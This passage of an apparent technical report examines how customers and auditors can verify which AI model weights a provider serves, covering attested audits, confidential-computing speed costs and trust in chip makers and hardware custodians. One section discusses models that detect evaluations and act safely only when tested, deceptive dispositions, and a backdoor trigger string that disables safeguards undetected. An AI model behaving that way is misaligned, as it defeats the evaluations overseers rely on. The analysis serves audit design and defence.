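The pilot does not reach the last stage of Attestable Audits. Trask and colleagues describe neither a published hash of the weights nor any check on Google's public endpoint, so a Gemini customer can't link the result to the model that answers their prompts. The evaluators presumably also relied on Google's word that the model it uploaded was the one it sells access to. Since AVERI could decrypt the individual answers, it could have narrowed this gap by sending harmless prompts to both the TEE and the public endpoint and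 comparing the answers using the statistical tests for substitution.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a deeper kind of audit, in which the auditor can also study what happens inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had argued that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design on the website of Tinfoil, whose platform Pour Demain used. The auditor can do four things:

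- record activations, the intermediate values that the model's layers compute
- change these values during a run to see how the answer changes (steering)
- see which of the model's specialized parts, or "experts", process each token
- measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

The owner keeps the weights and the inference code secret, and the auditor keeps its test methods secret. The design also restricts and monitors what the auditor exports, because activations reveal information about the weights. Many layers multiply an input x by a matrix of weights W to get y = Wx. If W were a single weight, an input of 2 and an output of 6 would show that the weight is 3. For a matrix with 8,192 columns, an auditor who could export 8,192 independent pairs of x and y could solve for every weight, apart from rounding errors.

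Pour Demain tested the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs and an interpretability tool from UK AISI. The overhead was 33% to 38%. As SemiAnalysis notes, GLM-5.1 is available under an open license, so the test put no secrets at risk. It shows that such tools work in a TEE on a very large model, but a developer would also want evidence that the export controls can withstand an auditor who tries to steal the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* presents a similar architecture and considers the underlying hardware ready for production, but the layer that gives auditors their measurements still has to be built and tested.

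McCann-Sayles and Verma say one benefit is that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. The TEE alone can't ensure this, because the owner chooses which file to load. To confirm that the file is correct, an auditor has to match its hash to the hash of the weights on a server in actual use.

### Internal and public deployments

Developers also run models for their own staff, often before release and with fewer restrictions. Outsiders know little about these deployments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have not given evaluators access to developers' live internal systems. The EU AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems that a company uses only internally. But Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that how those obligations would work for individual requests remains undeveloped.

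Suppose an auditor has signed a result for the weights with hash h, and the developer lets the auditor attest one internal server and one public server. If both servers report h, they have loaded the file that the auditor examined. The developer doesn't have to reveal anything to the public, since the auditor can announce that the hashes match.

If the hashes differ, the developer may still have done nothing wrong. The public server might run a quantized copy to save money, while staff already use next month's version and a research team needs a copy without refusals. Evidence of the conversion, from PREPARE or PAL\*M, can explain the quantized copy. But the auditor's result covers only h, and each of the other versions needs its own evaluation. Their priority depends on the risk. A copy without refusals that a few researchers use may deserve more attention than a public 4-bit copy.

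Neither outcome rules out a third model that the developer hasn't mentioned, since the auditor can't detect a machine that produces no attestation report. With a complete list of servers, the auditor could attest a random sample. If 10 of 1,000 servers ran an unreported model, a sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 10. The list would have to come from a source other than attestation, such as purchase records or on-site inspectors, and it would miss machines that the developer rents under another name. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including attestation, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production, but that they are ready only if the deployer cooperates.

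Two deployments with matching hashes can also carry different risks. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which adds the interface, data, safety filters and setting, and notes that systems using the same model can have very different risks. For example, the internal copy might be able to edit the company's source code, while the public copy might only answer questions through a safety filter.

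### From the same weights to the same behavior

If the hashes match, a customer can conclude that the served model has, in one sense, the same values as the one the auditor tested. Whatever the auditor learned about the weights is also true of the served copy. If the audited model is disposed to deceive people in certain situations, the served copy is too.

The auditor, however, learned only how the model responded to the prompts in the test. If a model gave no harmful answers to 500 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The result sets no such limit for other kinds of prompts.

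The same holds for tools and other conditions. Ansari observes that an AI agent's abilities may come as much from the surrounding software, including its memory and tools, as from the model. An audit of written answers is weak evidence about how the same weights behave when they control a computer.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deceptive behavior, argues that this awareness could worsen many threats from misaligned models, and that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to counter it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that secret questions protect against a related problem, in which a developer trains a model to behave safely only on the tasks in a particular evaluation. Secret questions offer less protection if the model can tell from the style of a prompt that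 it comes from a test. A model that is careful in tests and careless elsewhere has the same weights and the same hash in both settings, so checking the hash would not reveal the difference.

Backdoors are the extreme case. A model could drop all its safeguards when a prompt contains a certain string of ten characters. With 64 possible characters in each position, there are about 10¹⁸ such strings, so an auditor who tries a million prompts has practically no chance of finding the right one. If the audited file then goes into service, matching hashes confirm that customers are getting the same weights, including the backdoor.

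This exactness becomes an advantage once someone discovers the flaw. Every server that attests the same hash has the same backdoor, so customers can tell immediately from the hash whether they are affected.

### A new hash with every update

Each version needs its own evaluation, so a provider that updates its model every week needs 52 signed results a year. Existing arrangements are far slower. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to have their compliance independently audited once a year. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time even before a major release.

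Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and the review of each other's code had replaced hardware as the main bottleneck, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least on GPUs. Much of the legal and review work could carry over to the next version if nothing but the weights changes, and a TEE could then run the agreed tests automatically. Evaluations that depend on people are harder to repeat, such as the Gemini pilot, in which AVERI's staff judged the model's answers themselves.

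In the serving stage of Attestable Audits, the TEE loads weights only if they have matching evidence. Customers therefore never get an untested version, but an urgent safety fix has to wait for its audit. A provider could instead serve the new version immediately and let each customer's software decide whether to accept a hash with a full evaluation, with only the automatic tests, or with neither.

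Bicakci describes a Microsoft service for confidential inference whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the inference software and the system prompt. Approval allows the software to run but does not imply that anyone has evaluated the model. An evaluator could publish a similar list with the hashes of the model versions it has tested, along with the date and the test used for each.

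Evaluators also need a way to withdraw a result. If researchers find a new method of bypassing a model's safeguards, the old score is still authentic and stays in the log permanently. The evaluator can only add a notice of withdrawal, which the customer's software has to check for.

Frequent evaluation creates a problem because every published score gives the provider some information about the secret test. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. If 27 variants can each answer half of all possible questions, and their errors on a 500-question test are independent, the best will score about 54.5% on average through luck alone. A score tied to a hash would at least let customers check that they are getting the winning variant. To reveal the other 26 attempts, the audit software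 could record every run in the log and release a score to the provider only after the log has confirmed the entry.

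## Measured cost in speed and throughput

To give customers hardware evidence about every answer, a provider has to run its models in confidential mode all the time, which slows them down. Providers sell tokens, so they care mainly about throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all users. Users notice the time to the first token. In published tests, throughput losses range from nothing measurable to almost half. Most of this spread comes from the software and the type of load, so a single percentage means little unless both are specified.

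### Where the time goes

Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the most detailed comparison, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They tested a server containing eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. With it on, the GPUs calculated at practically the same speed and drew no more power. Confidential computing took up 700 MB of each GPU's 183 GB of usable memory. Delays arose where data or commands passed from one chip to another, because the hardware encrypts them there.

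The first delay occurs when the CPU sends commands to the GPU, often hundreds of small operations per token. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one operation took 3.45 microseconds (µs) without protection and 15.7 µs with it, a difference of about 12 µs. In a synthetic test with about 181 operations per token, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection. The extra time per step was more than 181 × 12 µs, and they advise treating 12 µs as a minimum. On a server with eight protected GPUs, the delay per operation rose to about 31 µs.

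Providers can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, a recorded series of operations that the GPU replays after a single command. When the synthetic test used one graph for the whole step, protection made the step only 4% longer.

Real inference software often records only parts of a step. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, vLLM still sent about 185 commands for each step, in which it produced one token for each of eight simultaneous requests. The expected delay is

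185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

Protection increased the time per step from 4.51 ms to 6.79 ms, and the commands account for the whole increase. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. With recording switched off entirely, throughput fell by 48%.

The 2.27 ms delay occurs once per step, however many requests the server is handling. With more requests, each step takes longer but produces more tokens, so the fixed delay matters less. Asad and Grunseid estimate that the delay would fall from 50% of the normal step time to about 15% at the batch sizes used in production.

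Another delay occurs when the CPU reads the new tokens back from the GPU after each step. Normally, the software starts the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through a temporary buffer and the software has to wait for it, which leaves the GPU idle. On SGLang, another open-source inference server, this wait reduced Qwen3-8B's throughput by 34% to 39%. At the highest load, GPU utilization dropped from 74% to 57%.

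This loss is a software problem. A patch moves the copy to a separate thread so that the next step can begin. With this and other patches, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

### Links between GPUs

When a model is split across several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results. On the B200 server, encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18%, and small messages took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs. Software can't remove this slowdown, but providers can limit the traffic by dividing the model differently.

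In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results at each layer. Asad and Grunseid tested this with MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights. The throughput loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs also delivered 94% as many tokens per second as eight, so the extra four added little throughput.

The length of the answer affects the loss more than the number of GPUs does. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% on answers of 256 tokens but only 1.1% on answers of 2,048 tokens. The model processes the whole prompt at once, which requires its GPUs to exchange a large amount of data. Generating each token of the answer requires little traffic, which the GPUs can send while they wait for data from their own memory. A service that writes one-line summaries of documents will therefore lose more than one that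 writes long reports.

Longer prompts increase the loss only with some ways of dividing the model among GPUs. In tests with 256-token answers and some optimizations turned off, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, was split between two GPUs. Over the same range, the loss for Qwen3.5-397B fell from 11.1% to 1.9% with attention kept whole on every GPU and only the model's experts distributed.

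### Attestation, loading and hashing

Attestation adds little to the time per answer. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. *EnclaveX* reports an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a CPU and GPU together. However, its test kept the verifier on the same machine to avoid network delays and skipped one signature check because the CPU was a pre-production model.

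*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source system for confidential inference, gives a more realistic figure. It uses Intel's online attestation service, and a report took 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 seconds the first time. The client's own checks took another 1.5 milliseconds. Clients can reuse a verified result for five minutes, so the average cost per answer is

2,032 ms / N + 1.5 ms

where N is the number of answers in those five minutes. At the measured speed of 88 tokens per second, a single user who requests one 128-token answer after another gets about 206 of them. Attestation then costs 11 ms per answer, or 0.8% of the 1.45 seconds that each answer takes. If many users share a server, each report covers more answers.

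Loading the weights takes longer than attestation. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB per second from CPU to GPU without protection and 3.5 to 10 GB per second with it, depending on the test. If the provider splits the 140 GB model evenly between two GPUs, copying it takes about 1.4 seconds without protection and 7 to 20 seconds with it. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and keeps it for weeks, but a provider that switches models on the same GPU many times a day has to wait each time.

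The server also has to hash the weights. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. The time depends on the hashing rate:

| Assumed rate | Time to hash 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 0.55 GB/s, roughly the rate in the PAL\*M test | 30 minutes |
| 2 GB/s, assumed for one fast CPU core | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| 32 GB/s, assumed for 16 such cores in parallel | 31 seconds |

Ordinary SHA-256 can't use several cores on a single file because each step depends on the result of the one before. A hash tree splits the file into blocks that the cores can hash independently, so the disks may become the bottleneck. If they deliver 10 GB per second, reading 1 TB takes 100 seconds, and 16 cores can hash it in that time. Even at 2 GB per second, a server that restarts once a week spends less than 0.1% of its time hashing. The delay matters more for a provider that starts extra servers when demand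 suddenly rises.

### Comparing the measurements

Researchers have reported the loss of throughput as a percentage of either normal speed or speed in confidential mode. If a server produces 100 tokens per second normally and 80 in confidential mode, the loss is 20% by the first method and 25% by the second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) uses the second method and reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. As percentages of normal speed, these are 15.0% and 17.5%.

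*EnclaveX* probably uses the second method too. For the largest batch, it gives a throughput overhead of 35.0% and a 35.2% increase in the time between tokens. That increase would lower throughput by only about 26%.

The following table gives all losses relative to normal speed:

| Source and model | GPUs | Load | Throughput lost | Extra time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 1 request | 15.4% | 9.2% |
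| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 64 requests | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| *OpenPcc*, Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | Median of 16 loads | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | 27.8% |
| *EnclaveX*, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 H200 | 1 request | About 39% | 11% to 38% |
| *EnclaveX*, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 H200 | 64 requests | About 26% | Not reported |
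| Asad and Grunseid, Qwen3-8B, unpatched | 1 B200 | 64 requests | 38.9% | 58% |
| Asad and Grunseid, Qwen2.5-72B, patched | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% | Not reported |
| Asad and Grunseid, MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 8 B200s | 32 requests | About 3% | Not reported |
| NVIDIA, Qwen3.5-397B, patched | HGX B300 server | 4 to 256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% | Not reported |

In the Berkeley test at 64 requests, the server produced 971 tokens per second normally and 943 in confidential mode. To serve the same traffic in confidential mode, a provider would need 971 / 943 = 1.03 times as many GPUs, or 30 more for a fleet of 1,000. At the 38.9% loss of the unpatched B200, the same fleet would need 637 more, which would give the provider good reason to reject confidential mode.

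The 2.9% figure may be too low for a busy server. In the same test, 64 simultaneous requests produced only about eight times as many tokens per second as one request. This could mean that long prompts or another part of the system limited the speed, which would hide part of the delay that protection causes.

*EnclaveX* measured a much larger loss with a similar model and the same number of requests. It used 8-bit weights, Nvidia's optimized inference software and a newer GPU, all of which shorten each step. If the delays for commands and copies stay the same, they make up a larger share of a shorter step. *EnclaveX* attributes the loss to encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU but didn't test whether patches would reduce it.

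Protection usually slows a single GPU by a smaller percentage as the load grows. In NVIDIA's multi-GPU test, however, the performance loss with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens rose from 2.0% at four requests to 7.5% at 128. Asad and Grunseid saw the same trend on eight GPUs, from no measurable loss at up to eight requests to 5.4% at 64 and 128. Both tests used patched software that had already removed most of the delay for commands and copies. The remaining loss came mainly from the links between GPUs, which carry more data as the load grows.

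NVIDIA claims that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. That is close to the best result in its table, and a provider should plan for a result closer to the worst. The lowest overhead figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, and Confidential.ai, which presumably also benefits if the overhead of confidential computing looks small. Still, both used the same kind of patches and got similar results for large models, and Asad and Grunseid also published the high losses they measured without the patches.

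Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's Anonym recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for servers like theirs. They did not measure which component caused the slowdown, so it is unclear how much patches would reduce it. Their tests also show that averages can be misleading when a server is nearly full. In confidential mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. Without confidential mode, it reached 1.01 requests per second with 40 in progress. At 32 requests, the median time to the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential server had started to queue requests.

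Some reported differences are measurement errors. Asad and Grunseid initially found a loss of 16% for a workload whose true loss was 2%. Earlier programs had left the GPU in a faulty state, and restarting the server fixed it.

### The cost of looking inside the model

Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 found an overhead of 33% to 38%, but this includes the effect of an interpretability tool, so it doesn't show how much protection slows ordinary inference. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% under normal settings on eight H200 GPUs.

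The tool copies out internal values while each layer runs. It can't do this when the GPU replays a recorded series of operations, so the server has to send every command separately, and each command takes longer in confidential mode. With recording switched off, the slowdown was already 33.1% without the tool, and 38.3% with it. These figures seem to come from a different model, since GLM-5.1's slowdown with the tool is listed in the table as 33.4%.

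McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending separate commands only for the layers the auditor wants to study and replaying recordings for the rest. They have not tested this, but it should remove most of the slowdown if the auditor needs only a few layers. For an audit that runs once per model version, a third more computing time is probably acceptable anyway.

### Models at the frontier

NVIDIA states that its HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. Eight B200s have 8 × 183 = 1,464 GB of usable memory, so a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fit and leave about 460 GB for conversations and other data. The largest model in these tests, GLM-5.1, is about three-quarters the size of such a model. A single-digit percentage loss is therefore a reasonable estimate for a trillion-weight model on one of these servers, as long as the provider uses patched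 software and most answers are not very short.

The estimate does not extend to services that spread one model over several servers. Services often do this so that some servers can process prompts while others generate the answers. The first group has to send its attention cache to the second. Normally, a network card can copy data directly from one server's GPU memory to another's, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data has to pass through both servers' CPUs, using the slow encrypted channel between CPU and GPU at each end.

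Moving the 33 GB attention cache of a 100,000-token conversation out of one GPU takes at least 3.3 seconds with protection, at 10 GB per second, compared with 0.6 seconds without it. If a server has several GPUs, each could send part of the cache at the same time. Asad and Grunseid did not test a service that moves caches this way, so the effect on throughput is unknown.

New hardware standards could remove this bottleneck by letting a GPU or network card join the CPU's protected environment without the temporary buffers. Intel and AMD have versions of this technology, but according to *EnclaveX*, Nvidia did not yet support them for its confidential GPUs.

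None of the tests in the table includes a rack-scale system such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs through the same type of direct link that connects the eight GPUs in an HGX server. The eight-GPU results suggest that the performance loss would depend on how much data the GPUs exchange. A provider that divides a model among all 72 GPUs might therefore lose more than one that runs nine separate copies on eight GPUs each.

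There is even less evidence about other companies' chips. *OpenPcc* describes Google's Private AI Compute as combining AMD's CPU protection, Google's TPUs and a proprietary attestation system, but gives no speed figures. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran the model on an ordinary CPU in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its results are weak evidence about Amazon's Trainium chips. This gap matters because large developers use several types of chip. Anthropic, for example, was serving Claude partly on TPUs in 2025.

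The following configurations are missing from all of these tests:

- one model spread over several confidential servers
- separate confidential servers for prompts and answers
- confidential mode on a whole rack of GPUs
- TPUs, Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs
- a large model on a server that checks a hash tree while loading and signs a receipt for every answer.

The last of these setups would give a customer the most complete evidence. Each part seems to add little overhead on its own, but none of these studies measured the combination under a heavy load.

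### Slower updates and harder debugging

Attestation also adds work for engineers. A provider that wants outsiders to check its software has to keep every build reproducible and publish the expected measurements for each release. If the provider deploys a release before customers have its measurements, the customers' software will reject the connection.

This slows down even small changes. Adding a line to a system prompt that belongs to the measured configuration requires the same steps as deploying a new inference server. During a gradual update, customers have to accept both the old and the new measurements, and someone has to withdraw the old ones afterward. A provider that wants low overhead will have to update often, because the developers of SGLang and other inference software are still working on the performance patches.

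Attestation also makes the provider depend on outside services. In *OpenPcc*, clients need a new report from Intel's attestation service every five minutes. If that service is down for longer than that, clients stop sending prompts even though the model is running normally. A provider could allow older reports, but customers would then have less recent evidence.

Debugging is harder because the tools engineers use to look inside a running program could also expose customers' data. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling and the GPU's usual timers, since precise timing can leak information. The timers sometimes returned negative values. This also affected speed, because inference software uses the timers at startup to choose the fastest version of each operation and can choose a slow one when the measurements are unusable. One of the patches switches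 to a different clock.

The servers in *OpenPcc* have no remote login, command line or administrator account, so engineers investigating a problem have to reproduce it on an unprotected copy, where it may not occur. The TPU sampling bug, for instance, appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Providers can add more logging to the protected program, but each addition changes the measurement, and customers will want to know that the logs don't contain their prompts.

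Privacy rules can also slow responses, even when encryption does not. *OpenPcc* deletes the attention cache after each request, so the server can't reuse it when the next prompt starts with the same text. In a long conversation, the model has to reprocess all the earlier turns for every answer. A provider that only wants to prove which weights it uses can keep the cache, as long as its measured code determines who may reuse it.

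## Whom the verifier still has to trust

A provider that accepts these costs can give every customer a valid attestation report. The report is convincing only to someone who trusts the organizations behind it. For the 140 GB model on a server with an Intel or AMD CPU and Nvidia GPUs, they are:

| Party | What the verifier relies on it to do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Build chips that measure software correctly, and protect the signing keys | Very little |
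| Firmware authors | Write firmware without flaws or hidden functions | The hash, and the source code if it is public |
| Attestation service | Report the result of its checks truthfully | Everything, by repeating the checks |
| Publisher of the reference values | List the hashes of the right software and weights | Open software and weights, by recomputing the hashes |
| Reviewers of the source code | Notice code that bypasses the verified weights | Public code, by reading it |
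| Whoever has custody of the machines | Prevent physical tampering | Nothing, from the report alone |

One company can fill several of these roles. Intel, for example, makes CPUs, certifies their keys, writes firmware and runs an attestation service. Each company also has its own suppliers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could alter a vendor's source code or tamper with hardware before it reaches the data center.

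### The Census study on Google Cloud

In April 2025, the Athens security company CENSUS published the results of an attempt to check as much of this as possible from the outside. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) covers joint attestation of an Intel CPU and an Nvidia H100 GPU on Google Cloud machines that were then open only to early users.

The attestation worked, and CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs CPU reports and got the same hash as Intel's version. But Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from the host, so customers had to trust its measurement. Google signed the firmware that starts each virtual machine but did not publish the source code, so customers could confirm that the firmware came from Google but not what it did.

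Even a review with access to source code can leave gaps. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module, it did not examine the program that signs the reports and could not get the source code of another Intel component.

CENSUS also concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a report, sign it again and produce a valid chain of certificates. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a verifier could not detect the forgery from the signature.

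Customers who use Intel's attestation service are trusting it instead of the hardware unless they compare its signed verdict with the original report. While testing, CENSUS found a bug that it reported to Intel and cites as evidence of this risk. Customers can avoid the service by downloading Intel's certificates and doing the checks themselves, but this takes more work.

Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU did not yet work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS had to link the two reports itself. The GPU's report did not cover the driver, so the CPU's measurements have to. Some of these gaps may have closed since.

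### When the provider owns the machines

Engineers designed confidential computing to protect a customer from a host. A hospital might rent a server from a cloud company, load its own software into a TEE and expect that the cloud company's staff cannot read its patients' records. The cloud company would gain little by attacking its own servers and could lose a large business. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose goal is that reading the protected data should not be an "economically or logically viable attack" for a machine's operator.

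Custody of the hardware matters more when the verifier wants to know which weights produce the answers. The party under suspicion may own the building, the machines and the weights. It can spend as long as it likes with the hardware, and it saves money on every answer from a cheaper model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for protecting the hardware's root of trust. That is reasonable if a cloud company hosts someone else's model, but it doesn't help a customer who distrusts the service provider.

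Many providers rent their servers, and their customers may not know from whom. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation does not identify the company hosting a virtual machine.

Researchers have shown that physical attacks can undermine attestation keys. SecurityWeek reports that these attacks also affect Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's protection.

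A valid signature shows only that the signer had a private key certified by the chip maker. The check gives the same result for a genuine chip and for a person with a copy of its key, so a verifier that cannot rule out a copied key cannot conclude that a genuine chip signed the evidence.

The report could contain the correct root hash even if no server had loaded those weights. Per-response receipts have the same weakness, because the verifier's only reason to trust their signing key is the report. The weakness also affects developers who send their weights to a customer's machines. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a system that keeps such weights encrypted until the customer's server passes attestation, and warns that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key used to make it was authorized or stolen.

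### What the chip makers promise

According to Rezabek and colleagues, the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server chips is meant to stop someone who passively reads the memory, but both companies exclude active tampering with the hardware from their threat models, which describe the attacks a product is meant to withstand.

Intel considers the published physical attacks out of scope and does not plan to list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It confirmed that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), when researchers extended the work to newer processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope and rules out mitigations for that reason.

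A chip maker may still fix a problem it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a different flaw that also requires physical access, and AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. A verifier can reject machines without the update.

Intel advises those who rely on attestation to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". The hospital can do this by choosing a cloud company with well-guarded data centers. A customer of an AI service usually can't, because the attestation report contains no information about the building that houses the servers. The chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, although these attacks matter most when the provider owns the servers.

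### Independent custody

One remedy is to have a third party hold the machines. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data center's owner is disinterested and would lose more from a discovered attack than it could gain. To let customers confirm who the owner is, they add a second root of trust, the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip with a certificate from the cloud company. Their method compares measurements recorded through the TPM with those in the CPU's report, and a match links the report to a machine that the cloud company vouches for. If this link fails, the customer still has ordinary attestation.

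The prototype uses Intel CPUs on Google Cloud. AMD's chips do not yet record all the measurements the method needs. A provider that owns its data centers would have to move its models to rented machines, and the security of the weights would then depend on another company. The cloud company is less neutral if it has invested in the AI developer or earns a share of its sales.

A signed statement of custody is a simpler way to identify a machine's owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a format that links the identifier in a CPU's report to a named owner. The signer may be the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, and the verifier decides which signers to trust. A verifier with a list of approved machines can reject a report signed with a key taken from any other machine. But if the provider signs for its own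 servers, the customer learns only that the machine is held by the provider, the party the customer is trying to check.

These statements can also become outdated. The draft has no way to withdraw an individual statement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. If a cloud company signs a statement in June 2026 and sells the server in June 2028, the server could still appear to belong to the cloud company for three years after the buyer gets it. A factory reset prevents this by giving the machine a new identifier. The cloud company can also revoke its signing certificate, but that invalidates every statement signed under it. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, which require more frequent renewals.

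An employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, compares the existing options in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*:

| Cloud | Signed statement of custody | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's standard confidential virtual machines | None, though work on one was reportedly under way | The report looks the same as one from a private machine running the same firmware |
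| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Outsiders cannot match Microsoft's software layer to its published source code |
| Amazon's Nitro | Yes, as part of the attestation | Amazon is both the root of trust and the custodian, and Nitro does not encrypt memory |

### Inspections and tamper evidence

If the provider keeps its own machines, independent inspectors could seal them and check the seals later. A broken seal would show that someone had opened a server. Technicians also open servers for repairs, so inspectors would need a record of every repair. An intact seal provides no evidence about what happened before the inspectors attached it, and a server may look untouched even if someone has already copied a key.

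According to the Ritual employee, a registry called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm that particular machines are under a particular company's control. Its operators plan to add the method from the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, which has the same name. Each CPU needs its own check, so checking a large fleet takes a lot of labor. At ten minutes per check, 1,000 servers with two CPUs each would take 333 hours, or more than eight weeks for one person. Inspectors also need access to buildings that developers have good reason to keep closed.

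### Revocation, a second chip maker and output tests

If a chip maker learns that someone has copied a key, it can revoke the certificate, and verifiers that check for revocations will then reject the key. Revocation is easy, but it works only after someone has noticed the theft. It also takes any legitimate machine using that key out of service until the machine gets a new key. The new key needs better physical protection because the hardware is still as easy to attack.

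A verifier could also ask for evidence from hardware by different makers, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge all of it. This helps less if one provider has custody of all the machines, because the published physical attacks affect both Intel and AMD. Servers with different CPUs may also use the same Nvidia GPUs.

Having different companies operate the machines helps more. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that one honest operator can expose a false result by getting a different result. For a language model, the comparison has to be statistical. Repeating a random 1% of requests with another operator adds about 1% to the computing bill, but every additional operator needs a copy of the weights, which for a closed model creates another opportunity for theft.

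Statistical tests of outputs do not depend on any chip maker's key, so they can reveal a substituted model even when the attestation report is valid. They take few resources to run and can catch a switch to a much smaller model, which is often the substitution that saves the provider the most money. But they need a trustworthy reference, and they may miss an 8-bit copy served by a provider with a stolen key.

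### Does attestation only move the trust?

A reader of the Ritual employee's post asked whether it amounted to "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" (GCE is Google's cloud computing service.) The employee replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that a large cloud company's custody addresses this problem. The employee conceded that the cloud companies would still be subject to their governments' demands.

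Remote attestation moves trust to the chip maker and the custodian, as critics point out. That can still help a customer, because an AI provider gains from secretly serving a smaller model and a chip maker such as Intel does not.

Defenders also argue that attestation makes cheating harder to organize. Without it, one engineer can replace a model by editing a configuration file, and customers have no signed evidence of what ran. To cheat with a copied key, a provider needs people with access to the hardware and others who run the false service. If ten people are involved and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting the fraud in a given year, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does. If someone did, customers who had kept their receipts would have a signed false statement for every affected answer.

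The Ritual employee quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's firmware before she moved to Apple. Glaze rejects the idea that confidential computing can remove the need to trust the host. She thinks its purpose is to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and that a company would be foolish to order the theft of that data when one whistleblower could destroy its business.

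The cost of a physical attack may not by itself deter a large AI provider. If the provider spends $500 million a year on computing and substituting a cheaper model saves 20%, it gains $100 million a year, probably far more than the attack would cost. The main deterrent is therefore the risk of exposure, and its strength depends on whether employees are free to speak and whether penalties exceed the savings. Attestation is more clearly useful against accidents and casual cost-cutting, because copying a hardware key takes deliberate effort.

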